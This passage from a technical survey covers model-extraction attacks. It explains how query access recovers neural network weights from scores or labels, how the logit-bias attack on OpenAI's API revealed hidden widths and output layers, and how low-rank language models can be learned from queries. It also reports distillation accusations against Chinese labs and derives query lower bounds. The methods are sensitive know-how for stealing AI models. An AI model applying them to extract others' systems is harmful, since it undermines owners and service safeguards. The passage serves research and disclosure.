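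After fixing both problems, Liu and colleagues ran the complete attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. Recovering a digit classifier took about 300 million queries and 1.8 hours, and recovering a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours. The attack recovered 99.7% and 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but the copies had every weight they needed for only about three quarters of inputs. The share of weights recovered is so much higher than the share of inputs because nearly 98% of the photograph network's weights are in its first layer, which is the easiest to recover. On 73% of the input space, the relative error of the output was at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. With 16 units per layer, the attack got stuck at the seventh layer.

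A longer search can find only some of the missing weights. If a unit switches only at inputs where a unit before it is off, the weight between them has no effect at those switching points, although it affects the output wherever both units are on. In one digit network, doubling the number of switching points reduced the weights missed by chance from 11 to 5, but 8 unreachable weights remained.

### Proofs for shallow networks

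The attacks on deep networks succeed in experiments, but no theorem guarantees that they work on every network, although such guarantees exist for shallow ones. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, trace the problem back to Eric Baum, who published an algorithm in 1991 that learns from labels. It provably finds a good approximation in polynomial time for networks of up to four units, and Baum had preliminary evidence that it could handle up to 200. Being able to choose the queries seems to matter a great deal here. Blum and Rivest proved that when the learner cannot choose the examples, deciding whether even a network of three threshold units fits them is NP-complete.

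In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved that the outputs of a network of sigmoid units, which have a smooth S-shaped response, on every possible input determine its architecture and weights, up to symmetries that leave the outputs unchanged. But the proof assumes that infinitely many outputs are known and gives no practical way to compute the weights.

For one hidden layer of ReLU units, the method in the toy example is exact if the owner returns exact numbers, no two units have parallel weights, and, for the sign test, there are no more units than inputs. An earlier theorem by Milli and colleagues covers one hidden layer when the owner also reveals the slope of the output at each query. In 2021, Daniely and Granot gave a polynomial-time algorithm for many networks with two hidden layers. It requires the weights to be in general position, which rules out special coincidences among them. It covers,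 for example, most networks whose first hidden layer has fewer units than both the input and the second hidden layer. Like the attacks of 2020, it needs numerical outputs.

### Recovery from labels

The toy network shows how much less an attacker learns from labels. Suppose the owner answers yes when f is positive and no otherwise. The boundary between yes and no follows the line x₁ − x₂ = 1.5 where the first unit is off, and the line x₁ + 8x₂ = 9 where it is on. The lines meet at about (2.33, 0.83), so the boundary bends there.

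An attacker can follow the boundary by repeated bisection and find the bend. Labels give the boundary's direction on each side of the bend but not how fast f changes across the boundary, so the attacker cannot subtract f's slope on one side from its slope on the other. The bend also gives only one point on the line where the unit switches. A second bend would fix that line's direction, but this boundary crosses the line only once, so no number of labels can determine the unit's weights.

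More inputs make the problem easier. With 784 inputs, a first-layer unit switches along a 783-dimensional surface, and each bend contains a 782-dimensional piece of that surface, so two different bends usually determine it. Deeper layers need more bends because many earlier units are off at any given bend.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) gave the first label-only attack that recovers ReLU networks up to functional equivalence. The networks had up to 100,000 parameters, and the attack took several hours on one processor core. But according to Carlini and colleagues, the networks had at most four hidden units, because the attack still had to guess every combination of signs.

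Carlini and colleagues' own 2024 attack avoids this guessing. From a bend, the attacker walks along the boundary in both directions until a unit in a later layer causes another bend. This usually happens sooner on the side where the target unit is on, because its changing output affects the later layers too. The team found that later units' values changed about 1.2 times as fast on that side. A single bend can easily give the wrong answer, so the attacker takes a majority vote over 100 to 1,000 bends.

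The team tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers, 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters. On a 256-core machine, recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours, and finding the signs took another 8.5. Most weights were accurate to at least 18 bits, or about four parts in a million. An outsider could not have carried out this attack, because the program computed slopes from the network's actual weights, began recovering each layer with exact copies of the earlier ones, and skipped working out which bends belong to the same unit. That last step would have taken weeks, since it meant comparing every pair among a million bends.

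Chen, Tang and colleagues made that step much faster in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026). They roughly estimate a unit's weights from each bend and group the bends with similar estimates, instead of testing each pair of bends with a large matrix calculation. They estimated that the old method would take almost 1,500 hours for the second layer of a network with 64 units per layer. Their method recovered that layer, except for the signs, in 4.2 hours using only labels. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so the attacker can combine bends from different positions.

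The 2024 paper's claim of polynomial extraction also depends on finding bends for every unit with a reasonable number of queries, as Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*. In trained networks, some units are almost always on, and the number of queries needed to see one switch off can grow exponentially with depth. Leaving such a unit out makes the copy wrong and can prevent the attacker from recovering later layers. Ito, Miura and Todo treat the unit as always on and recover its contribution from bends caused by the next layer, so the copy is correct only for inputs at which the unit stays on.

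In September 2026, Ito and colleagues recovered trained deep networks using only labels, which they believe was a first. They replaced the walks with a calculation that needs no further queries. On the side of a bend where a unit is on, the direction perpendicular to the boundary includes a multiple of the unit's weights. In the toy network, the unit's weights are (1, 2), and the perpendicular direction is (1, 8) on one side of the bend and (−2, 2) on the other. The cosine of the angle between the weights and the perpendicular direction is 0.94 on the first side and 0.32 on the second, so the first side is probably where the unit is on. For deeper layers, the method also needs about 50 bends per unit and a correction for the distortion that earlier layers introduce.

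The researchers compared the two methods on a network with five layers of 128 units. They gave both methods the same 50 bends per unit and exact information about everything except the signs. The new calculation got 506 of 510 signs right, and the walks got 337.

The complete attack worked on digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. It recovered every unit except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs, and the copies agreed with the originals on at least 98.4% of 100,000 random inputs. These inputs were noise, and some of the missing units might be on more often for real images, so agreement on real images could be lower.

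### The cost of an exact copy

Queries have become the main expense, especially when the owner returns only labels:

| Year | Answers | Recovered | Queries | Time | Accuracy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | scores | one hidden layer of 128 units | 3 million | under 1 hour | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2025 | scores | eight layers of 8 units, with gaps | 300 million | 1.8 hours | output error up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ on 73% of inputs |
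| 2024 | labels, plus inside information | four layers, 832 units | not comparable | 24.5 hours | usually 18 bits or more |
| 2026 | labels | second layer of 64 units, without signs | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 2026 | labels | convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2026 | labels | four layers of 16 units | 5.3 billion | 2 minutes after collecting bends | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
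| 2026 | labels | six layers of 16 units | 106 billion | over 1 hour after collecting bends | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per parameter. The label-only attack on six layers used about 7.5 million per parameter, for a network with only about 14,000 parameters. Nearly all of these queries went into collecting 400,000 bends in the boundary, at about 264,000 queries each. At each bend, the attacker must measure the boundary's direction on both sides, and each measurement takes a separate search for almost every one of the 784 inputs.

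At Amazon's 2019 price, 106 billion queries would cost $10.6 million, and at a thousand queries a second they would take more than three years. That is too much to spend on a small digit classifier that anyone can train on public data. The attacker pays no query fees if the owner has shipped the model inside a scrambled program that runs on the attacker's own device, a case that Carlini and colleagues included in their threat model.

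The attacks also assume the attacker knows the architecture, the owner computes with high precision and the service accepts any real number as input. An image service that accepts only ordinary pictures, with 256 brightness levels per colour, would not allow such fine bisection. Carlini and colleagues expected their attack to fail on activation functions that are not piecewise linear, but Chen and colleagues cite later attacks on networks that use such functions.

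### Approximate copies from invented inputs

Attackers who only want a similar classifier can train a copy on the owner's answers. If they have no suitable images, they can use a data-free attack, in which a second network, the generator, creates them. The attacker trains the generator to produce inputs on which the copy and the hidden model disagree, then trains the copy on the owner's answers to them. Repeating these steps steers the generator toward inputs the copy still gets wrong. These attacks need neither exact arithmetic nor ReLU units, and the copy can have a different architecture.

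Papers on data-free model stealing cite a reduction by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which shows that any query-synthesis learner is also an extraction attack. The reduction justifies using invented inputs, but it limits the number of queries an attack needs only if the learner has a proven limit. Training a generator against a deep image classifier has no such limit, so only experiments can show how many queries it takes.

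Oliynyk and colleagues found in 2025 that data-free attacks need on average more than 100 queries for every example in the hidden model's training set. Shafran and colleagues discuss an attack that uses 20 million queries, or 400 for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

The exact attack of 2020 used about 50 queries for each of the 60,000 training digits, fewer than a typical data-free attack. The label-only attack on six layers used about 1.8 million per digit. The comparison is loose, because the number of queries needed for exact recovery depends on the size and depth of the network, not on the amount of training data. Still, it suggests that exact recovery can take fewer queries than a data-free attack when the network is shallow and returns precise scores, but not when it is deep and returns only labels.

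*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) combines the two approaches. It first recovers the directions of a network's weight vectors, using the hidden model's slopes, internal activations and parameters, and then trains the reconstruction on predicted labels. For two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the reconstructions agreed with the originals on 56.4% and 58.3% of predictions. This was better than training on labels alone, but low for an attacker with so much access to the model's internals.

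The same study found that the choice of activation function can greatly affect how many units the attack recovers. In the deepest hidden layer of its largest synthetic network, the attack recovered no units when the network used ReLU, but between 51 and 57 when it used leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. Layers behind leaky units are easier to recover, probably because these units never block the signal completely.

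## Learning a language model from its token probabilities

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The learner queries the model with a prefix of its choice and gets either the probabilities for the next token or a sample, which is a continuation drawn at random from the model's distribution. Samples are less informative, because the learner has to send the same prefix many times to estimate a probability. Estimating a probability near 50% to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 samples.

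The attacks on ReLU networks start at the first layer and rely on tiny changes to the input, which are impossible when the input is a list of tokens. Language models are also far larger and contain components that those attacks can't handle, such as attention. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) starts from the last layer instead.

### Recovering the output layer

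For each prefix p, a transformer computes a hidden state g(p), which is a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies g(p) by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary, to produce l scores called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The hidden width h is much smaller than l. In the LLaMA models, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, while l is 32,000. Each logit vector is a linear combination of the h columns of W, so if an attacker collects more than h logit vectors, at least one will be a linear combination of the others.

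Take a model with four tokens, A to D, and a hidden width of 2. The secret rows of W are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (2, −1) for D. The attacker sends three prefixes and sees only the logits:

| Prefix | Hidden state (secret) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

The third row of logits is the second minus the first, so two rows are enough to produce the whole table, and its rank is 2. More prefixes would not raise the rank, so the attacker concludes that the hidden width is 2.

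The same table gives the output layer. In the first two rows, A has the logits 1 and 3, B has 2 and 1, C has 3 and 4, and D has 0 and 5. These pairs are the rows of W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix G, whose columns are the first two hidden states. The attacker doesn't know G, so it can't work out the individual weights, but the rows of W have the same linear relations as the logit pairs. In both, C is the sum of A and B, and D is twice A minus B.

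The owner could replace W with WG, where G is any invertible matrix, and undo the change in the hidden states without altering any output. An attacker can therefore recover W only up to such a linear change of coordinates. In principle, an attacker could narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, but Carlini and colleagues know of no efficient way to do it.

On a real model, rounding errors keep the table's rank from being exactly h. The attacker computes the table's singular values, which measure how far it extends in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. The method was off by at most one for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

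Commercial services did not return all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens to steer the output. The attacker uses the bias to push four chosen tokens into the top five, alongside the originally most likely token. A log-probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Suppose the attacker adds 10 to a token's logit, and the service returns −0.5 for that token and −1.5 for the originally most likely one. The difference is 1, so without the bias the first token's logit is 9 below the other's.

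Each query reveals four logits in this way. To find the width, the attacker needs slightly more than h prefixes, and slightly more than h tokens for each. For a width of 2,048, that is about a million queries. The full output layer requires every token in the vocabulary, or about 26 million queries if there are 50,000 tokens. The actual attacks needed somewhat more:

| OpenAI model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost | Queries for the output layer | Cost |
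|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | under 40 million | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | under 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the tests, and it confirmed that all the widths were right. The team did not extract the output layers of the two larger models. For ada and babbage, the typical error per weight was below 0.0007, after allowing for the unknown matrix G.

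Hiding the log-probabilities does not stop the attack if customers can still set a bias. The attacker can use bisection to find the bias at which a token becomes the most likely. That bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit. The most precise version of this attack takes 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the 0.25 needed when the log-probabilities are visible.

The output layer is a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the earlier steps are not linear. A competitor may be more interested in the model's width than in these weights, since the width often indicates the size of the whole model.

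After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent it or make it more expensive. The changes resembled the researchers' suggestions, which included refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities and replacing the bias with a list of banned tokens. The researchers also suggested padding the last layer with dummy dimensions, which made GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768.

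### Learning the whole distribution

The attack on the output layer uses predictions of a single token. In another line of research, the goal is to copy the model's whole distribution over texts, using longer continuations. This research grew out of L*, the algorithm for learning finite automata, and began with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a fixed number of states, which an observer can't see. At each step, it emits a visible symbol at random, with probabilities that depend on its current state, then moves to a random next state.

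Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins at random and tosses it over and over. One coin lands heads 80% of the time, the other 20%. This is a hidden Markov model with two states that never switch. What an observer should expect depends on the tosses so far:

| First two tosses | Chance that it is the 80% coin | Next toss is heads | Next two are heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 94.1% | 76.5% | 60.5% |
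| One of each | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Two tails | 5.9% | 23.5% | 7.5% |

L* would treat each distinct row as a new state. Longer runs of heads keep producing new rows, so the number of states would grow without limit. But the middle row is halfway between the other two, and for histories of any given length, all the rows can be computed from two of them.

Rank can therefore be defined without mentioning hidden states. For each t, there is a table with a row for every history of t symbols and a column for every possible continuation up to a total length of T. Each cell holds the probability of that continuation after that history. A distribution has rank S if none of these tables has a rank above S. A hidden Markov model with S states has rank S or less.

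Even a low-rank distribution can be hard to learn from random samples. For example, a hidden Markov model can generate 50 random bits followed by the parity of a secret subset of them, with that last bit wrong 10% of the time. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can recover such a subset from random samples. A learner that can choose prefixes can recover it easily. It sends 50 bits of which only the first is 1, asks for the last bit 21 times and takes the majority answer. If that answer is 1, the first bit belongs to the subset. Repeating this for every position takes 1,050 queries, and the chance of any mistake is below one in 10,000.

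Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, asked whether chosen prefixes help as much in general. They measured the copy's error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. In their first theorem, the learner can request the exact probability of any continuation after any history. With two symbols, such a learner can copy any distribution of rank r to within a distance ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in r, T, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

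Kakade and colleagues' second theorem covers a learner who receives only sampled continuations. Here the running time also depends on the number of symbols and on 1/Δ, where Δ is what they call the distribution's fidelity. The noisy parities have high enough fidelity, but some hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity, which makes the guarantee useless for them. Whether an efficient algorithm exists for those models was left open.

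*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proved that an efficient algorithm exists for learning any low-rank language model. For any η between 0 and 1, the algorithm returns a copy within total variation distance η of the original, with probability at least 1 − η. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank S, the number of symbols, the sequence length T and 1/η. The theorem does not specify the exponents, so the number of queries for a particular model cannot be calculated from it.

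Without sampling errors, the algorithm would work like this:

1. For each length t, choose at most S histories whose rows can be combined to give every other row.
2. Record the probabilities of the next symbol after each chosen history.
3. Extend each chosen history by each symbol, and record how to write the resulting row as a combination of the rows chosen for length t + 1.
4. To generate text, keep track of the coefficients that express the current history in terms of the chosen ones. Use them to compute the probabilities of the next symbol, draw it, and update the coefficients with the records from step 3.

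The choice in step 1 affects how much the errors grow. In the coin example, two heads and two tails are a good choice. Two heads and one of each would also work in principle, but the learner would then have to compute the row for two tails as twice the row for one of each minus the row for two heads, and doubling a row estimated from samples doubles its error. Liu and Moitra use the fact that there is always a choice that keeps every coefficient between −1 and 1.

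Errors can still build up as the copy generates text. An error that grows by 10% with each symbol becomes almost 14,000 times as large after 100 symbols. Liu and Moitra prevent this by correcting the estimate at every step, solving an optimisation problem to find the closest distribution of a permitted form. They measure closeness by relative entropy instead of total variation distance, because the correction then cannot increase the error. It requires more computation for each symbol but no further access to the original.

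The guarantee covers text that the model tends to write by itself, which may not include the prompts that users send. If the model reacts to one secret code, as the six-digit lock does, a copy that ignores the code can still be very close to the original in total variation distance, so the theorem doesn't make such codes any easier to guess.

### Whether real models have low rank

A transformer's design does not ensure that its distribution has a small rank in this sense. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for a similar structure in the logits instead of the probabilities. Each row of their table corresponds to a history, and each column to a continuation plus one further token. The cell holds that token's logit after the history and the continuation. If the continuation is empty, this is the table from the attack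 on the output layer, and its rank cannot exceed the hidden width. This limit does not apply to longer continuations, but the researchers found that low-rank tables approximated those of a wide range of models. The researchers could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

Their second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), turned this finding into a theorem. A model has logit rank d if no such table has a rank above d. Such a model is equivalent to a simple recurrent model that stores d numbers, multiplies them by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position, and computes the next logits from the result. Samples alone are again insufficient, because even a model of logit rank 2 can contain a noisy parity. The learner therefore needs a logit oracle, which returns the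 log-probabilities of all next tokens for any prefix.

Real models fit this description only approximately, so the theorem allows for an error ε in the logits, averaged over histories and continuations drawn mostly from the model itself. Given such a model, a polynomial-time algorithm produces a copy whose total variation distance from the original is at most a polynomial in ε, d, the vocabulary size and the length T. This bound is informative only if ε is small enough to offset the other terms. Golowich and colleagues assume ε falls as fast as 1/dᶜ for a sufficiently large constant c.

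The theorem's assumption is far stronger than their measurements support. They took 4,000 histories and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens from OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, and approximated its logits with tables of rank 5 to 500. The error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1, where d is the rank. At that rate, increasing the rank from 5 to 500 reduces the error by only 37%, and reducing it to a tenth would require ten billion times the rank. The error hardly changed with smaller samples of histories and continuations, which suggests that the pattern also holds for much larger tables.

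The team ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The resulting copy, which has rank 4,000, produces something like English. In one of its stories, a baby bear is upset, "but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

An attacker may also have trouble finding a logit oracle. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that returned all its logits, although Golowich and colleagues describe such oracles as common among commercial services. Carlini's team had to reconstruct the logits using the bias setting, and providers have since made this harder. Liu and Moitra's algorithm needs only sampled continuations, but its guarantee requires the probabilities themselves to have low rank.

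### Distillation

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The student can have a different architecture, and the training doesn't use the teacher's weights. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The answers can be ordinary text, so distillation works even if the service running the teacher hides all probabilities.

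Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude without permission. By Anthropic's count, they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the three from technical evidence such as IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases from what other companies had observed.

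These prompts were meant to produce training material. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that DeepSeek could train on the grades. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

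Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, which Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

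By September, Anthropic's count of exchanges attributed to Alibaba had grown to over 151 million for May to July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. This period overlaps with that of the earlier count, so the two counts should not be added together. Anthropic was by then accusing seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Also in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI asserted that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

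The best-documented replies to distillation accusations concern Moonshot. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that White House official Michael Kratsios alleged the company had targeted Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot team member Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on July 1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days.

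That timeline is open to question, because Freifeld reports that Anthropic had shut off access to its Fable models after US restrictions on June 12, so at least some people could use them before then. The reply also doesn't address the exchanges with older Claude models that Anthropic reported in February. These weaknesses in the reply don't prove the accusation, though, and Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers saw a lack of evidence for it.

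The Chinese government rejected the accusations altogether. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the spokesperson said that the accusations lacked any evidence and were a double standard, since many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry did not name those companies.

### What the theorems imply for distillation

A company can't use the query-complexity theorems to estimate how many exchanges it needs to distil a model like Claude. The theorems give upper bounds for learning an entire distribution, and they assume a structure that such models have at best approximately. The company usually wants certain abilities, such as coding, and starts with a student model that has already learned a great deal from other text, so the student may need far fewer exchanges than a learner that starts with nothing. But no theorem guarantees that the student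 will gain the teacher's abilities, however many exchanges it learns from.

The noisy parities show how much the choice of prompts can matter. Someone who only collects a model's random output may be unable to find a pattern that a thousand well-chosen prefixes would expose. Distillers also choose their prompts, but they do it to get good training examples, whereas the algorithms choose prompts to distinguish between possible models.

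The number of queries is also a poor measure of how much someone has copied. Recovering babbage's output layer took up to 40 million queries, more than the 28.8 million exchanges in the June accusation. The attacker obtained only a single matrix, which cannot generate text without the rest of the model. An exchange with Claude can contain a long worked solution, and a student model trained on millions of these exchanges may learn to solve similar problems without copying any of Claude's weights.

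In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that the company's new countermeasures reduce harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. If the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba fell by 90 percent, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as Anthropic had attributed to all three companies in February.

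## How many queries any attacker needs

Each attack described so far shows that a certain number of queries is enough, but a better attack might need far fewer. A lower bound is a proof that no attack can succeed with fewer than a given number of queries, however much computing power the attacker has.

### Counting the possible answers

If the owner answers only yes or no, q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers. Each sequence leads the attacker to submit one copy, so the attack can end in at most 2^q different copies. If the hypothesis class contains N functions and the attacker must be able to identify any of them, then 2^q must be at least N, which means q must be at least log₂ N.

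Making random choices barely reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, gives a lower bound of log₂ N − 1 queries for attackers who only need to succeed with probability 3/4, where N is the number of candidate functions. If the owner picks the function uniformly at random, an attack with q queries succeeds with probability at most 2^q/N, so this limit halves with each query fewer than log₂ N.

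For halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, the candidates are the infinitely many points of the unit sphere, so here the argument must compare areas. A copy has a geometric error of at most ε only if the hidden vector lies in the small round cap of points within distance ε of it. The caps around the 2^q possible copies must cover the whole sphere, because the attack fails for any hidden vector outside them.

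The surface of the sphere has d − 1 dimensions, so the area of a small cap is proportional to ε^(d−1), and it is always less than that fraction of the sphere. The attacker therefore needs more than (1/ε)^(d−1) caps, which gives

q ≥ (d − 1) log₂(1/ε).

For d = 64 and ε = 0.0001, this is 63 × 13.29, or about 837. The exact area of a cap is about a twentieth of ε⁶³, which raises the bound to 842. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues credit a sphere-counting bound of this order to a 2009 paper by Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni. A similar bound comes from packing the sphere with candidates more than 2ε apart, so that no copy is close enough to two of them. Doubling the distance lowers the bound by one query per dimension of the surface, or 63 here.

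The algorithms for halfspaces come close to this limit:

| Method | Queries for d = 64, ε = 0.0001 | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Any attack | at least 842 | lower bound |
| Ellipsoid method | 900 | measured on one classifier of digits |
| Ellipsoid method | about 1,180 | rule of thumb from random classifiers |
| Dimension coupling | 1,512 | guaranteed to be enough |
| Kelner's method | about 5,600 | guaranteed to be enough |

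The measured attack used only 7% more queries than the lower bound. An attack with 800 queries would succeed on fewer than one in a trillion halfspaces if their weight vectors were spread evenly over the sphere. With two features, the lower bound is almost exactly log₂(π/ε), the number of queries bisection on a circle takes, so bisection is essentially optimal in that case.

More informative answers lower the bound. A confidence value given to four decimal places has about 10,000 possible values, so it can convey as much information as 13.3 yes-or-no answers. The bound for the same halfspace then falls from 842 queries to 64. If the confidence values are exact, an attacker can recover the halfspace by solving equations, which takes 65 queries.

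For deep networks, the known attacks use far more queries than the counting bound. The six-layer network that Ito and colleagues recovered from labels has about 14,000 parameters. Writing down each one to the accuracy they reached takes about 17 bits, so the counting bound is roughly 240,000 queries, while their attack used 106 billion. Much better attacks may exist, or the bound may be far below the number of queries needed, as it is for some classes of model.

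### One marked input

The counting bound is accurate only if the attacker can keep finding queries that split the remaining candidates roughly in half. This fails for a model that accepts exactly one of N inputs, as the six-digit lock does. There are N such models, so the counting bound is log₂ N, but each rejection rules out only one of them, and the attacker needs N − 1 queries in the worst case. The lock is an automaton with eight states over ten digits. There are at most 2²⁴⁸ such automata, so the counting bound for that class is at most 248, yet finding the lock's code can take 999,999 queries.

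Angluin proved a more general version. Suppose a class contains N different sets, and any two of them have exactly the same inputs in common. If the owner says yes to those shared inputs and no to all others, each answer rules out at most one set, so the attacker again needs N − 1 queries. For example, a lender might approve everyone with a good credit score, plus anyone who enters one secret reference number. An attacker could learn the whole credit rule and still have to try all but one of the possible numbers.

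Linear classifiers look much simpler than locks, but with yes/no features a halfspace can behave like one. Consider the rule

x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ > 2.5.

The input (1, 0, 1, 1) scores 3, and every other input scores 2 or less. A rule can single out any input in the same way, with a weight of 1 for each feature that should be 1, a weight of −1 for each feature that should be 0, and a threshold half a point below the highest possible score. With n features there are 2ⁿ of these rules, which Angluin writes as logical conjunctions, so exact recovery can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For 30 features, that is over a billion queries, or about $107,000 at Amazon's 2019 price. The counting bound for all halfspaces over 30 yes/no features is at most 900 queries, because n features allow no more than 2^(n²) halfspaces.

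These rules are hard to find because the service restricts its inputs. If it accepted any real number, an attacker who knew the form of the rule could set one feature to 1,000 and the rest to 0, and the label would give the sign of that feature's weight. Thirty such queries, one for each feature, would reveal the whole rule, which matches the counting bound for 2³⁰ candidates.

Having one example that gets a yes can help just as much. Lowd and Meek point out that an attacker who has such an example can recover any conjunction with n queries, by changing one feature at a time and noting which changes flip the label. Attacks that assume the attacker starts with one input of each class may therefore leave out the step that takes the most queries.

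A decision tree can also accept a single input that is hard to find. A tree that checks 20 yes/no inputs in a row and rejects at the first wrong value has only 21 leaves, but recovering it exactly can take 2²⁰ − 1 queries, or about a million. The algorithm of Kushilevitz and Mansour needs only polynomially many queries in the number of leaves because it allows some error, and a copy of this tree that always rejects is wrong on only one of the roughly million possible inputs.

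Approximate copies are easy to obtain even if some inputs are far more common than others. Angluin shows that a learner can approximate a model that marks one string of n bits using a number of random labelled examples proportional to n, for any fixed accuracy and confidence. If the marked string appears in the examples, the learner knows the answer. Otherwise, the learner picks any string that hasn't appeared, because a string missing from so many examples is probably too rare to matter.

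### Teaching dimension

Counting measures how many candidates there are, but the marked input shows that ruling them out can also take many queries. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) introduced a way to measure how much evidence this requires. A helpful teacher knows the hidden function f and shows labelled examples until no other function in the class fits them. The teaching dimension is the number of examples the best teacher needs for the hardest f in the class.

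No attacker can recover every function in the class exactly with fewer queries than this. When an attack identifies f, its queries and their answers have ruled out every other function in the class, so a teacher could use them as examples to teach f.

However, teaching can be much easier than attacking because the teacher knows f. If one of N inputs is marked, the teacher only has to show that input, so the teaching dimension is 1, while an attacker needs up to N − 1 queries. Adding the function that returns no on every input to the class raises the teaching dimension to N, because the teacher then has to show every input to rule out a marked one.

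The extended teaching dimension, or ETD, depends less on which functions are in the class, because it considers every possible labelling h of the inputs, whether or not h is in the class. A specifying set for h is a set of inputs on which at most one function in the class agrees with h. The ETD is the size of the smallest specifying set for the hardest h, meaning the one that needs the most inputs. When each function in the class marks exactly one of N inputs, the hardest h labels every input "no", and its smallest specifying set has N − 1 inputs.

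Small classes show how these measures differ:

| Class | Functions | Counting bound | Teaching dimension | ETD | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cutoff on seven ordered inputs | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Any labelling of three inputs | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One marked input among eight | 8 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
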